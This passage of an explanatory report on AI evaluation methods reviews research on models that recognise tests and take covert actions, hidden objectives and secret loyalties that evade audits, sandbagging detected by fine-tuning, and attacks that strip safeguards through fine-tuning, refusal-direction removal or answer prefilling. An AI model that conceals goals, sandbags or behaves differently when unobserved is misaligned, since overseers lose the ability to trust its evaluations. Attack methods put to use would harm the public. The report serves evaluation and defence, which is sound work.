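An evaluator who wants to detect a known kind of lie should therefore ask for access to one layer near the output before asking for all layers, and should collect labelled examples of that kind of lie. If the kind of lie is unknown, these results give little reason to expect more layers to help.

The study has narrower implications for attacks because Goyal and colleagues varied access to activations, but not to gradients or fine-tuning, and none of their tasks involved searching for harmful outputs. The fairness and manipulation results also come from classifiers with only five inputs. An evaluator can't use any of these curves to work out how many extra queries would make up for missing gradients in a search for jailbreaks.

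### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators may also need deeper access because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, argues this for tests of deception and loss of human control. A model that can deceive and recognise an evaluation could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and more test prompts wouldn't reveal the difference.

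Apollo Research's most direct evidence comes from an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3, an older reasoning model. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through an answer.

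A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the tool works. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately, and the rebuilt versions account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

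The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and nobody can check directly whether a model "suspects" anything. But the descriptions change as one would expect. They show less suspicion when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrite a test to be more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they show signs of unspoken suspicion 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding actions and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

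For Mythos Preview, Anthropic classified 7.6% of turns in its automated behavioural tests as showing some awareness of the test, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% as ambiguous. How much misbehaviour could this hide? Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share $s$ of turns. If its suspicion has nothing to do with how tempting the situation is, then

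$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}}{1-s}$$

The true rate is only 8% higher than the observed rate when $s = 0.076$, and 35% higher when $s = 0.26$. But suspicion was especially common in a few kinds of scenario, such as those in which the model faces a shutdown or has a lot of autonomy with high stakes. If a model suspected a test in 90% of turns in such a scenario, the true rate there could be ten times the observed rate.

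Anthropic also suppressed activations associated with recognising a test in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, which matters when evaluating the risk from attackers. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and the model still misbehaved less often overall than two earlier Claude models that had no such suppression. Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In some transcripts from Mythos 5.1, activation readings suggested that the model thought it was in an artificial test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway.

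Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that models always recognize tests and that this materially affects any black-box result. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, and Apollo, which tests models for all the leading developers, has an interest in deeper access. Test recognition may well have little effect on the results of a misuse test built from realistic requests. Apollo's case is much stronger for tests of how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved, because those scenarios are hard to make realistic and especially likely to be recognized as tests.

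Raw activations would be of limited use to most outside evaluators here, because training a tool like Anthropic's requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, which an outsider can't do with a closed one. Apollo suggests a more practical option: developers who can suppress test recognition in their own evaluations should offer outsiders a version with the same control. The evaluator could then run every test with and without the suppression and compare the results, and wouldn't need to receive any activations.

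### Finding a fault that nobody has described

In the experiments on lies and test recognition, the researchers knew what to look for. In an auditing game, by contrast, one group plants a fault in a model, and others investigate the model without being told what the fault is.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the system that scores models during training, and to conceal that objective. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team that had access only through the API, the interface customers use to send queries, did not.

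Four teams are too few to settle much, because if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the query-only team. The game also didn't test access to the weights separately from access to the training data. Anthropic writes that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments on this model worked by helping auditors trace its odd behaviour back to the training data, so an evaluator who gets the weights without the data can't expect the same success.

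Anthropic later gave the same model to automated auditors that had no access to the training data. Auditors with the activation reader uncovered the objective 12–15% of the time, while those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours (for example, a subtle preference for Russia's interests), and trained each version not to disclose its behaviour. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

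With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. The next two tools also used a second model, but had the target write the user's side of the conversation (53.2%) or continue an answer that the auditor had begun (51.6%). Without the second model to vary the attempts, none of the three methods did better than ordinary chat.

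Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One tool pushed the target's activations towards honesty, but targets then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. In other cases, the agent didn't follow up good evidence in the activations. A more capable agent might make better use of these tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest.

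Their results suggest two requests that would be easy to grant but are missing from most lists of access. Evaluators could ask to write the beginning of the model's answer and to use the model without the chat format, both of which someone who stole the model could do.

Evaluators may also need to know what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly favour a particular person or organisation. Five prompting techniques never detected this loyalty, even when the auditors knew what condition would activate it. Detection rose modestly when they instead knew whom the model favoured. Each result comes from only 30 answers, so zero detections in one test rules out only detection rates above about 10%, but the zeros were consistent across techniques and models. For some faults, a developer who shares its suspicions may help an evaluator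 more than one who only grants more queries.

### Hidden abilities, fine-tuning and gradients

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it during tests (sandbagging). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built a game around sandbagging with five models. Two performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. Marks and colleagues had not included models without hidden problems, so their game could not measure false alarms.

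The auditors, a team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours with the models. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but could not compute gradients or train anything. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three innocent models and judged only Cedar fit for release, though it was sandbagging on most of the tests. Their activation probes had given Cedar high scores for deception, but double negatives in other models also triggered the probes, and the auditors didn't trust them.

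In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer from a test, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one model that was not sandbagging. But they lost confidence in their earlier correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagger, because they ran out of time to train it on the one test where it underperformed. Their final score was two out of five, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

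This was one team with five models, too few to give a reliable estimate of how often such an audit would work. The later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. The training therefore did more than undo the sandbagging. It also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by ten points on one test. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an evaluator who needs to know what an attacker could get out of a model doesn't have to know whether the model was hiding it.

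There is less evidence that gradients help. Casper and colleagues' best evidence came from image models, and in part of Hofer and colleagues' test, random choices did at least as well as gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues' tools didn't compute gradients on the target, and Taylor and colleagues began allowing gradients and training in the same phase. So none of these experiments shows what gradients alone add for an auditor of a frontier model.

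A fine-tuning service computes gradients on the developer's servers, so an evaluator can get some of the benefit of gradients without receiving them. This is a reason to ask for fine-tuning access first. An evaluator who also needs the gradients themselves, for instance to imitate how someone who has stolen the model's weights would search for prompts, should have a specific search in mind and enough time to run it.

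### What testing from outside does better

Even so, queries can provide strong evidence without deeper access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, partly because it provides the most conclusive evidence. If a model gives a harmful answer, nobody can dispute that the system produced it. An activation reading needs interpretation and may contain invented details.

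Black-box tests also don't depend on how a model works internally, so an auditor can run the same test on models from different companies, or repeat it after an update, without building new tools. An activation probe trained on one model usually has to be retrained for the next. Black-box tests expose less of the developer's technology than other kinds of audit. They also cost less, so auditors can run them more often.

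Querying the finished product also tests parts of the system that the weights don't contain. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the service may pass the conversation to an older model. Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit with this fallback switched on, in about 720 investigations, and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures because the older models were less well aligned. An evaluator with access only to Fable's full weights would have missed this effect.

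Cen and Alur object mainly to the idea that every audit needs the whole training pipeline. They acknowledge that black-box access can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they follow good practice, and that auditors may also need token probabilities or related open models. Cen also co-authored the study by Goyal and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. The later paper exposes a weakness in the earlier argument: if a developer substitutes answers, the predictions alone may not reveal it. An evaluator can reduce that risk by sending some of the same queries through an ordinary customer account, if the agreement allows it.

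Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much further access an audit needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor states a starting presumption and then works out what evidence could overturn it. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help make a biological weapon. If the evaluator presumes that the claim is true, only a harmful answer can overturn it, and queries may be enough to find one. If the evaluator presumes that the model is dangerous, a few hundred refusals won't overturn that, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. The evaluator would need access to a helpful-only version and probably to fine-tuning. The developer would also have a reason to grant that access, because refusing would leave the presumption of danger in place.

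## Using tests on the weights as a safety margin for a closed model

Fine-tuning access is useful even for a closed model that nobody is likely to steal. Users will try prompts that the evaluator never thought of. Engineers prepare for loads they can't foresee by building structures to withstand more stress than they expect. The argument for doing the same with a model is that if it still can't give dangerous help after an evaluator retrains it to, a clever prompt probably won't get that help either.

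### The assumption behind a safety factor

Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of 2 design it to hold twice the greatest load it should ever carry. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists what the spare strength has to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, mistakes in the theory of how the bridge might fail, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Nobody can calculate a meaningful probability for the last three, which is a large part of why engineers leave a margin. Che and colleagues take the idea from *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) and treat a model tampering attack, or weight-level test, as the heavy load and an unforeseen jailbreak as the lighter one.

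This kind of reasoning depends on an assumption that *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) spells out for toxicology, that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. Toxicologists rely on it when they take a dose that did animals no visible harm and divide it, often by 10 because people may be more sensitive than mice and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Hansson adds that a safety factor typically guards against one type of failure, so a structure may need one factor for bending out of shape and another for metal fatigue.

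Is fine-tuning a larger dose of the same thing as prompting? The first section's inequality might suggest so, because the worst behaviour over all reachable weights and all prompts is at least as bad as the worst over prompts alone. But that holds only because the larger set includes the original model and every possible prompt. A real test covers a few retrained versions $R_0$ and a fixed list of questions $Q$, so the safety margin requires

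$$\max_{x \in X} B(x;\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta' \in R_0}\,\max_{x \in Q} B(x;\theta')$$

There is no logical guarantee that a short round of fine-tuning will bring out everything a prompt could. Theory gives the idea a little support. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for certain transformers (the usual design of language models), adjusting the weights can make the model memorise datasets that no tuned prompt can make it reproduce, however long the prompt. So some changes are possible only through the weights, but the evidence that short fine-tuning also covers what prompts can do has to come from experiments.

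### Eleven attacks on the same models

Che and colleagues ran the main experiment on versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, an old open model with 8 billion parameters. They suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology with eight unlearning methods, which are kinds of training meant to remove knowledge. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

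They also tested jailbreaks on nine existing versions of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two searched for text with gradients, one used the probabilities of words, one had a language model keep rewriting the text, and one was a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The six weight-level tests were:

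- two that added optimised changes to the model's activations, one at the input and one in a hidden layer;
- one that deleted the least important 15% of the weights;
- one that fine-tuned the model on harmless text;
- two that fine-tuned it on biology papers or, for the jailbreak tests, on examples of compliance. One adjusted all the weights, and the other trained a small set of added ones.

The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the original model and for the best checkpoint from four of the eight unlearning methods. The last column is a conversation score, which Che and colleagues used to check that a model could still write fluently.

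| Model | Untouched | After the best prompt attack | After the best weight-level test | Conversation score, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

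Representation rerouting trains the model to push its activations on the forbidden topic in unrelated directions. It lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, barely better than guessing. The best prompt attack recovered two of the 44 lost points (about 5%), while the best weight-level test recovered 40 (91%). An evaluator with only the prompt results would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, although most of it was still in the weights.

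The two gradient-guided searches were the most effective of the five prompt attacks, but even they raised this model's accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the best checkpoints from all eight methods, the best prompt attack raised accuracy by 4.5 points and the best weight-level test by 34. In this experiment, having the weights helped far more with retraining the model than with guiding a search for prompts. Retraining also took less compute, since some fine-tuning attacks used a single training step while the gradient-guided searches ran the model thousands of times. A single step on biology papers with no hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That step can hardly have taught the model so much, so it must have uncovered knowledge that was already there.

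Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

The comparison puts prompt attacks at some disadvantage. Che and colleagues required every attack to make the same change for all questions, so that a success would show recovered knowledge and not a trick that forces one particular answer. This requirement did not weaken fine-tuning, but it made the prompt-rewriting method much weaker, because that method normally tailors each prompt to a request, as real attackers can.

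### How reliable the margin was

The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers couldn't see, on 60 of the 65. In the jailbreak tests, it did at least as well as prompting on eight of nine models, and the exception was the model trained to comply with everything. Prompts also beat the weight-level tests on WMDP-Bio for the original Llama model, by 0.75 to 0.71. Neither of those models had anything suppressed, so no evaluator would have passed them.

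A more worrying exception is Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning generally didn't exceed Cascade's success on the jailbreak models, although models that were weak against one tended to be weak against the other. All the other attacks were single messages, so the margin is best supported for single prompts, but a skilled user of a hosted model will usually hold a conversation.

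The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent trials would, because checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another. If each of the eight unlearning methods counts as one trial, even finding no exceptions would leave an exception rate of up to 31% possible for a new method (with 95% confidence).

Che and colleagues also compared how well the attacks worked across models. The success rates of the prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other. The gentler weight-level tests (changing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text) also tended to succeed on the models that were weak against prompts. When they used results from three attacks to predict the worst that prompts could do, including weight-level tests among the three improved the prediction from 0.77 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Including these tests didn't consistently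 improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success.

In this analysis, each model has a score for its weakness to each of eleven attacks, and three combinations of those scores accounted for 89% of the variation among the models. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, which would support the safety-margin argument. But the most important of the three combinations mainly separates the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from all the others, which fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning is just a stronger form of prompting.

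An evaluator can use harmful fine-tuning to estimate an upper limit on what prompts could bring out of a model. The gentler weight-level tests are better for judging which of two models is more likely to break under prompting.

### Running the test on a closed model

The developer can run the training on examples that the evaluator supplies, then let the evaluator query the result. A possible procedure is:

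1. Choose the dangerous task, and fix in advance the score that would count as a failure.
2. Take the exact checkpoint that the developer plans to release, plus a reference version without the safeguard under test.
3. Write training examples that show the task done well, and keep the test questions separate from them.
4. Fine-tune both versions in the same way, with many different settings, and save checkpoints along the way.
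5. Measure the dangerous ability and general ability at each checkpoint.
6. Run the best available prompt attacks on the original checkpoint and compare.

An ordinary customer account may not be enough for the training. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service screened customers' training data for harmful content, while Google's Vertex AI did not. If the screening rejects the evaluator's examples, the evaluator learns only about the screening, so the agreement should exempt the test from screening.

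The developer has an interest in a good result, and even an honest team can get one by accident if it trains the model badly. As with prompt campaigns, the evaluator can check the method on a reference model, here a copy in which the developer has hidden a harmless ability behind a password. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built eleven such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By setting one component of the activations close to its value in an honest model, they recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. A slightly wrong method can make an ability look absent. Adding a push to the activations in the same direction often failed, because the hidden ability returned only once that component passed a threshold.

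The choice of training examples matters for the same reason. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model to stop refusing wasn't enough to bring out abilities it was deliberately hiding. They also warn that examples written by a different model may disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to safety.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, fine-tuned models with six different defences and measured them at 21 points during training. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with, so an evaluator who stopped early would often have overrated the defence. They recommend reporting the whole curve together with general ability, and giving an undefended model the same training for comparison. They also cite a useful check from earlier work on adversarial attacks, confirming that doubling the length of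 the attack no longer raises its success.

Longer training makes the ceiling less likely to be too low, but it can also raise it too far by teaching the model things that no prompt would have brought out. To check for this, the evaluator can run the same training on a model of similar size that never saw the hazardous material. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the ability.

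Tests on the weights should also limit how much general ability an attack may remove, because a ruined model can agree to harmful requests without being able to help with them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried 40 settings for each attack and accepted only results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its score on that test from 59% to 18%. The limit also exposes defences that work by damaging the model. TAR resisted most of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning, but the models it protected could barely hold a conversation even before anyone attacked them.

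Suppose guessing scores 25% on the dangerous task and the evaluator has set 50% as the failure line. If the best fine-tuned checkpoint reaches 33%, the evaluator can report that single prompts are unlikely to get the model much above 33%, along with the training budget and the exceptions that Che and colleagues found. If the checkpoint reaches 66%, the ceiling on prompt attacks is above the failure line, so the evaluator has to rely on the results of the prompt attacks themselves.

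### Nearly every model fails

In his 2025 talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper argues that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a closed model. He estimates that the best resistance then available lasted for a few dozen training examples. Hossain and colleagues, including Casper, later found an effective attack on each of 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The worst version of each model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

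A pass is therefore much more informative than a failure. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the fine-tuning test is failed by 99.5% of the models that some prompt can break and 95% of the models that no prompt can break. A pass would then divide the odds that a prompt can break the model by ten, but a failure would raise them by only about 5%.

The final scores are also a poor way to rank safeguards. In the table above, weight-level tests reached a lower score against RMU than against representation rerouting (0.57 versus 0.66), but prompts reached a higher one (0.34 versus 0.28). An evaluator who chose by fine-tuning score would have picked RMU, which was the weaker of the two against ordinary users.

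A model that has the dangerous ability and relies on refusals will almost certainly fail these tests, and a helpful-only version would show much the same thing without any training. The margin is most useful for testing a claim that the model lacks an ability, for example because the developer kept the relevant material out of its training data. Such a model could realistically pass, and a pass would be better evidence for the claim than any number of refused prompts.

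### When a heavier load misses a weakness

Even a pass can mislead if the safeguard was designed around the test. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, examined two defences against harmful fine-tuning. One of them, SEAM, makes such training damage the model's general ability. They attacked SEAM by removing the refusal direction from the weights, which required no training or gradient-based search. On a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, the attack raised the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 2% to 73%, counting a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked.

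That attack still requires the weights, so it is a weight-level test and doesn't contradict the claim about prompts. Kuo and colleagues also tried writing the opening words of the model's answer, which some hosted services allow. On a smaller model with SEAM, this raised the success rate from 3% to 20%. An evaluator who saw harmful fine-tuning ruin the model might have called it safe and missed this much simpler attack. The two defences are known to fail when the attacker varies the fine-tuning, so a wider search might have led to the right verdict. Still, the example shows why the evaluator should run several kinds of weight-level test and also try prompts.

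It is also unclear whether Che and colleagues' results hold for larger models, because all the models they tested had 8 billion parameters and were derived from the same original. Replications of their full comparison on larger models are hard to find, even in 2026. Hossain and colleagues came closest, with preliminary runs on two larger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. Larger models therefore seem no harder to retrain. But Hossain and colleagues ran no prompt attacks, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning still elicits more harmful behavior from a large model than prompts do. The difference may be smaller for a frontier model, which can follow much longer and more complicated prompts than Llama 3 8B.

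The ceiling may not carry over to a different task either. Che and colleagues tried to predict scores on the AI Security Institute's biology test from weight-level results on WMDP-Bio. Models good at one test are usually good at the other, and after controlling for this, they found that most of the weight-level results predicted little. An evaluator worried about help with laboratory work should therefore fine-tune and test on laboratory work rather than multiple-choice questions.

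Finally, a weight-level test leaves out the classifiers and everything else around the model. If a hosted service only blocks answers, a ceiling measured on the model alone also holds for the service. But a service can also add abilities. A model with web search can look up facts that its weights don't contain, and a user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt, so the evaluator should give the fine-tuned versions the tools and documents that a customer could use.

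## Testing as if the weights had leaked

If the attackers being considered include people who steal the weights, fine-tuning is an attack they could use, as well as a way to add a safety margin to prompt tests. The evaluator therefore needs to know what fine-tuning would enable them to do.

### What a leak changes

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't correct mistakes in the stolen copy. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI can't recall any of the copies.

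A thief might keep the model secret or publish it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes four groups who could misuse published weights: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the model developer's. These groups can help one another. For example, an ordinary user can simply download a version that a professional team has published with the safeguards removed.

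Attackers also gain time. Let $C(\theta,m)$ be the score that weights $\theta$ reach on a dangerous task with elicitation method $m$, and let $M_t$ be the methods that the attacker can afford in year $t$. As long as old methods stay available and affordable,

$$\max_{m \in M_{2026}} C(\theta,m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M_{2028}} C(\theta,m)$$

The weights stay the same, but better training methods, better tools and cheaper computing can raise the best score. The developer can retire a hosted model before 2028, but a stolen copy will still be around.

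The evaluator therefore has to find out what the model can do after someone has retrained it, and its refusal rate at launch matters very little.

### Imitating the thief

1. Fix the attacker's budget, data and skill before any training starts.
2. Remove the refusals, and check that the model's general ability has survived.
3. Train the model further on the dangerous domain, keeping the test questions out of the training data.
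4. Add the tools that the attacker would use, such as web search or a terminal.
5. Compare the result with what the attacker could already get elsewhere.
6. Leave a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

The budget in the first step can change the result. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, or 500 GPUs running for six weeks. An evaluator who trains on eight GPUs for an afternoon spends about $64, a hobbyist's budget.

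The evaluator should report scores after the second step separately from scores after the third. If a model goes from 0% to 40% when it stops refusing, and from 40% to 45% after training on the domain, the model already had almost all of the ability and a thief could use it with little effort. If the scores are 10% and 45%, the thief also needs good training data and people who know how to use it to reach 45%.

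The margin in the last step has to be a guess, but evaluators can base it on how much methods have improved in the past. They can take a two-year-old open-weight model and measure the dangerous ability twice, once with the best methods from its release date and once with today's. If the score rises from 30% to 42%, a new model should probably score at least 12 points below the failure line. Future methods might improve faster than past ones did.

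### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The main public example of such a test is the one OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

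The researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% without lowering general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. In early experiments the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

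The closed comparison was a version of o3 without refusals. The open ones were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
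| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols that experts had never put online | Worse | Clearly better, even before retraining |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The results on Gryphon Free Response show why an evaluator has to remove refusals before testing. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of 20%.

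Retraining improved hacking much less. The team trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use.

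Retrying helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional set with 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but would probably set off an alarm long before the last one when attacking a live network.

### What the comparison left out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't retrain the rival open models, and so underestimated what those models could do at worst. If the same training had added five points to DeepSeek's score, gpt-oss's lead on the SecureBio tests would have disappeared. The omission probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so correcting it would probably strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. But the study leaves open how dangerous the rival models already were.

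The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is roughly the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. But METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, and a great deal may have depended on it. (o3 also fell short of the experts on the newer TroubleshootingBench.)

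METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for the threshold. OpenAI first described a holistic process, then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it did not share. The retrained model mostly scored below o3, but readers can't check how close it came to the threshold that mattered for the release.

Other gaps also make the ceiling uncertain. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and their tools as simple, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR's review also didn't consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which a malicious user could then modify further.

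### How far the baselines have moved

The 2025 comparisons are out of date. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it compared Ergo with other open and closed models on twelve benchmarks of coding, science and office work. Ergo beat GPT-5.5, the closed model whose safeguards AISI had been testing in April, on all twelve. By this measure, attackers could download a more capable model within eight months of those tests.

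These tests show that o3 and DeepSeek R1-0528 are no longer the best models an attacker can get, although they don't cover biology or hacking and Amazon ran many of them itself. An evaluator who repeats the gpt-oss study today should compare against models such as Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and retrain at least the strongest of them the same way as the target.

For a closed model, the same comparison shows what a thief would gain. On Amazon's internal software test, Ergo solved 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85%. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench Science, where the best open model scored 36% and GPT-6 Astra scored 68%, so a thief would gain much more from stealing a closed model there. The gap on a dangerous task could be larger or smaller than either, so the evaluator has to measure it directly.

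Rising baselines can also hide a growing danger. If each new open model scores only three points above the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, no single release adds much, but after ten releases attackers have a model that scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this. The evaluator should therefore report the absolute score as well as the difference from the baseline.

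### How long the safeguards last

A leak could do less harm if the safeguards in the weights survived retraining. Durability is the amount of retraining a safeguard withstands, and measurements of it depend heavily on who does the testing. Researchers who propose defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, none has withstood more than several hundred training steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

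Hossain and colleagues published the TamperBench toolkit in February 2026 to try to make such measurements comparable. They ran nine attacks on each of the 21 open models mentioned in the previous section. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered its internal representations while it ran. The harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

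The most effective attack trains the model on prompts that already contain a kind of jailbreak. It averaged 0.84 and was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective, at 0.82. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, so a customer can weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. Against malicious attacks, four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on a general knowledge test from around 40% to below 10%, and attackers could still make those models harmful. TAR did slightly better on one model, lowering average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on the other two.

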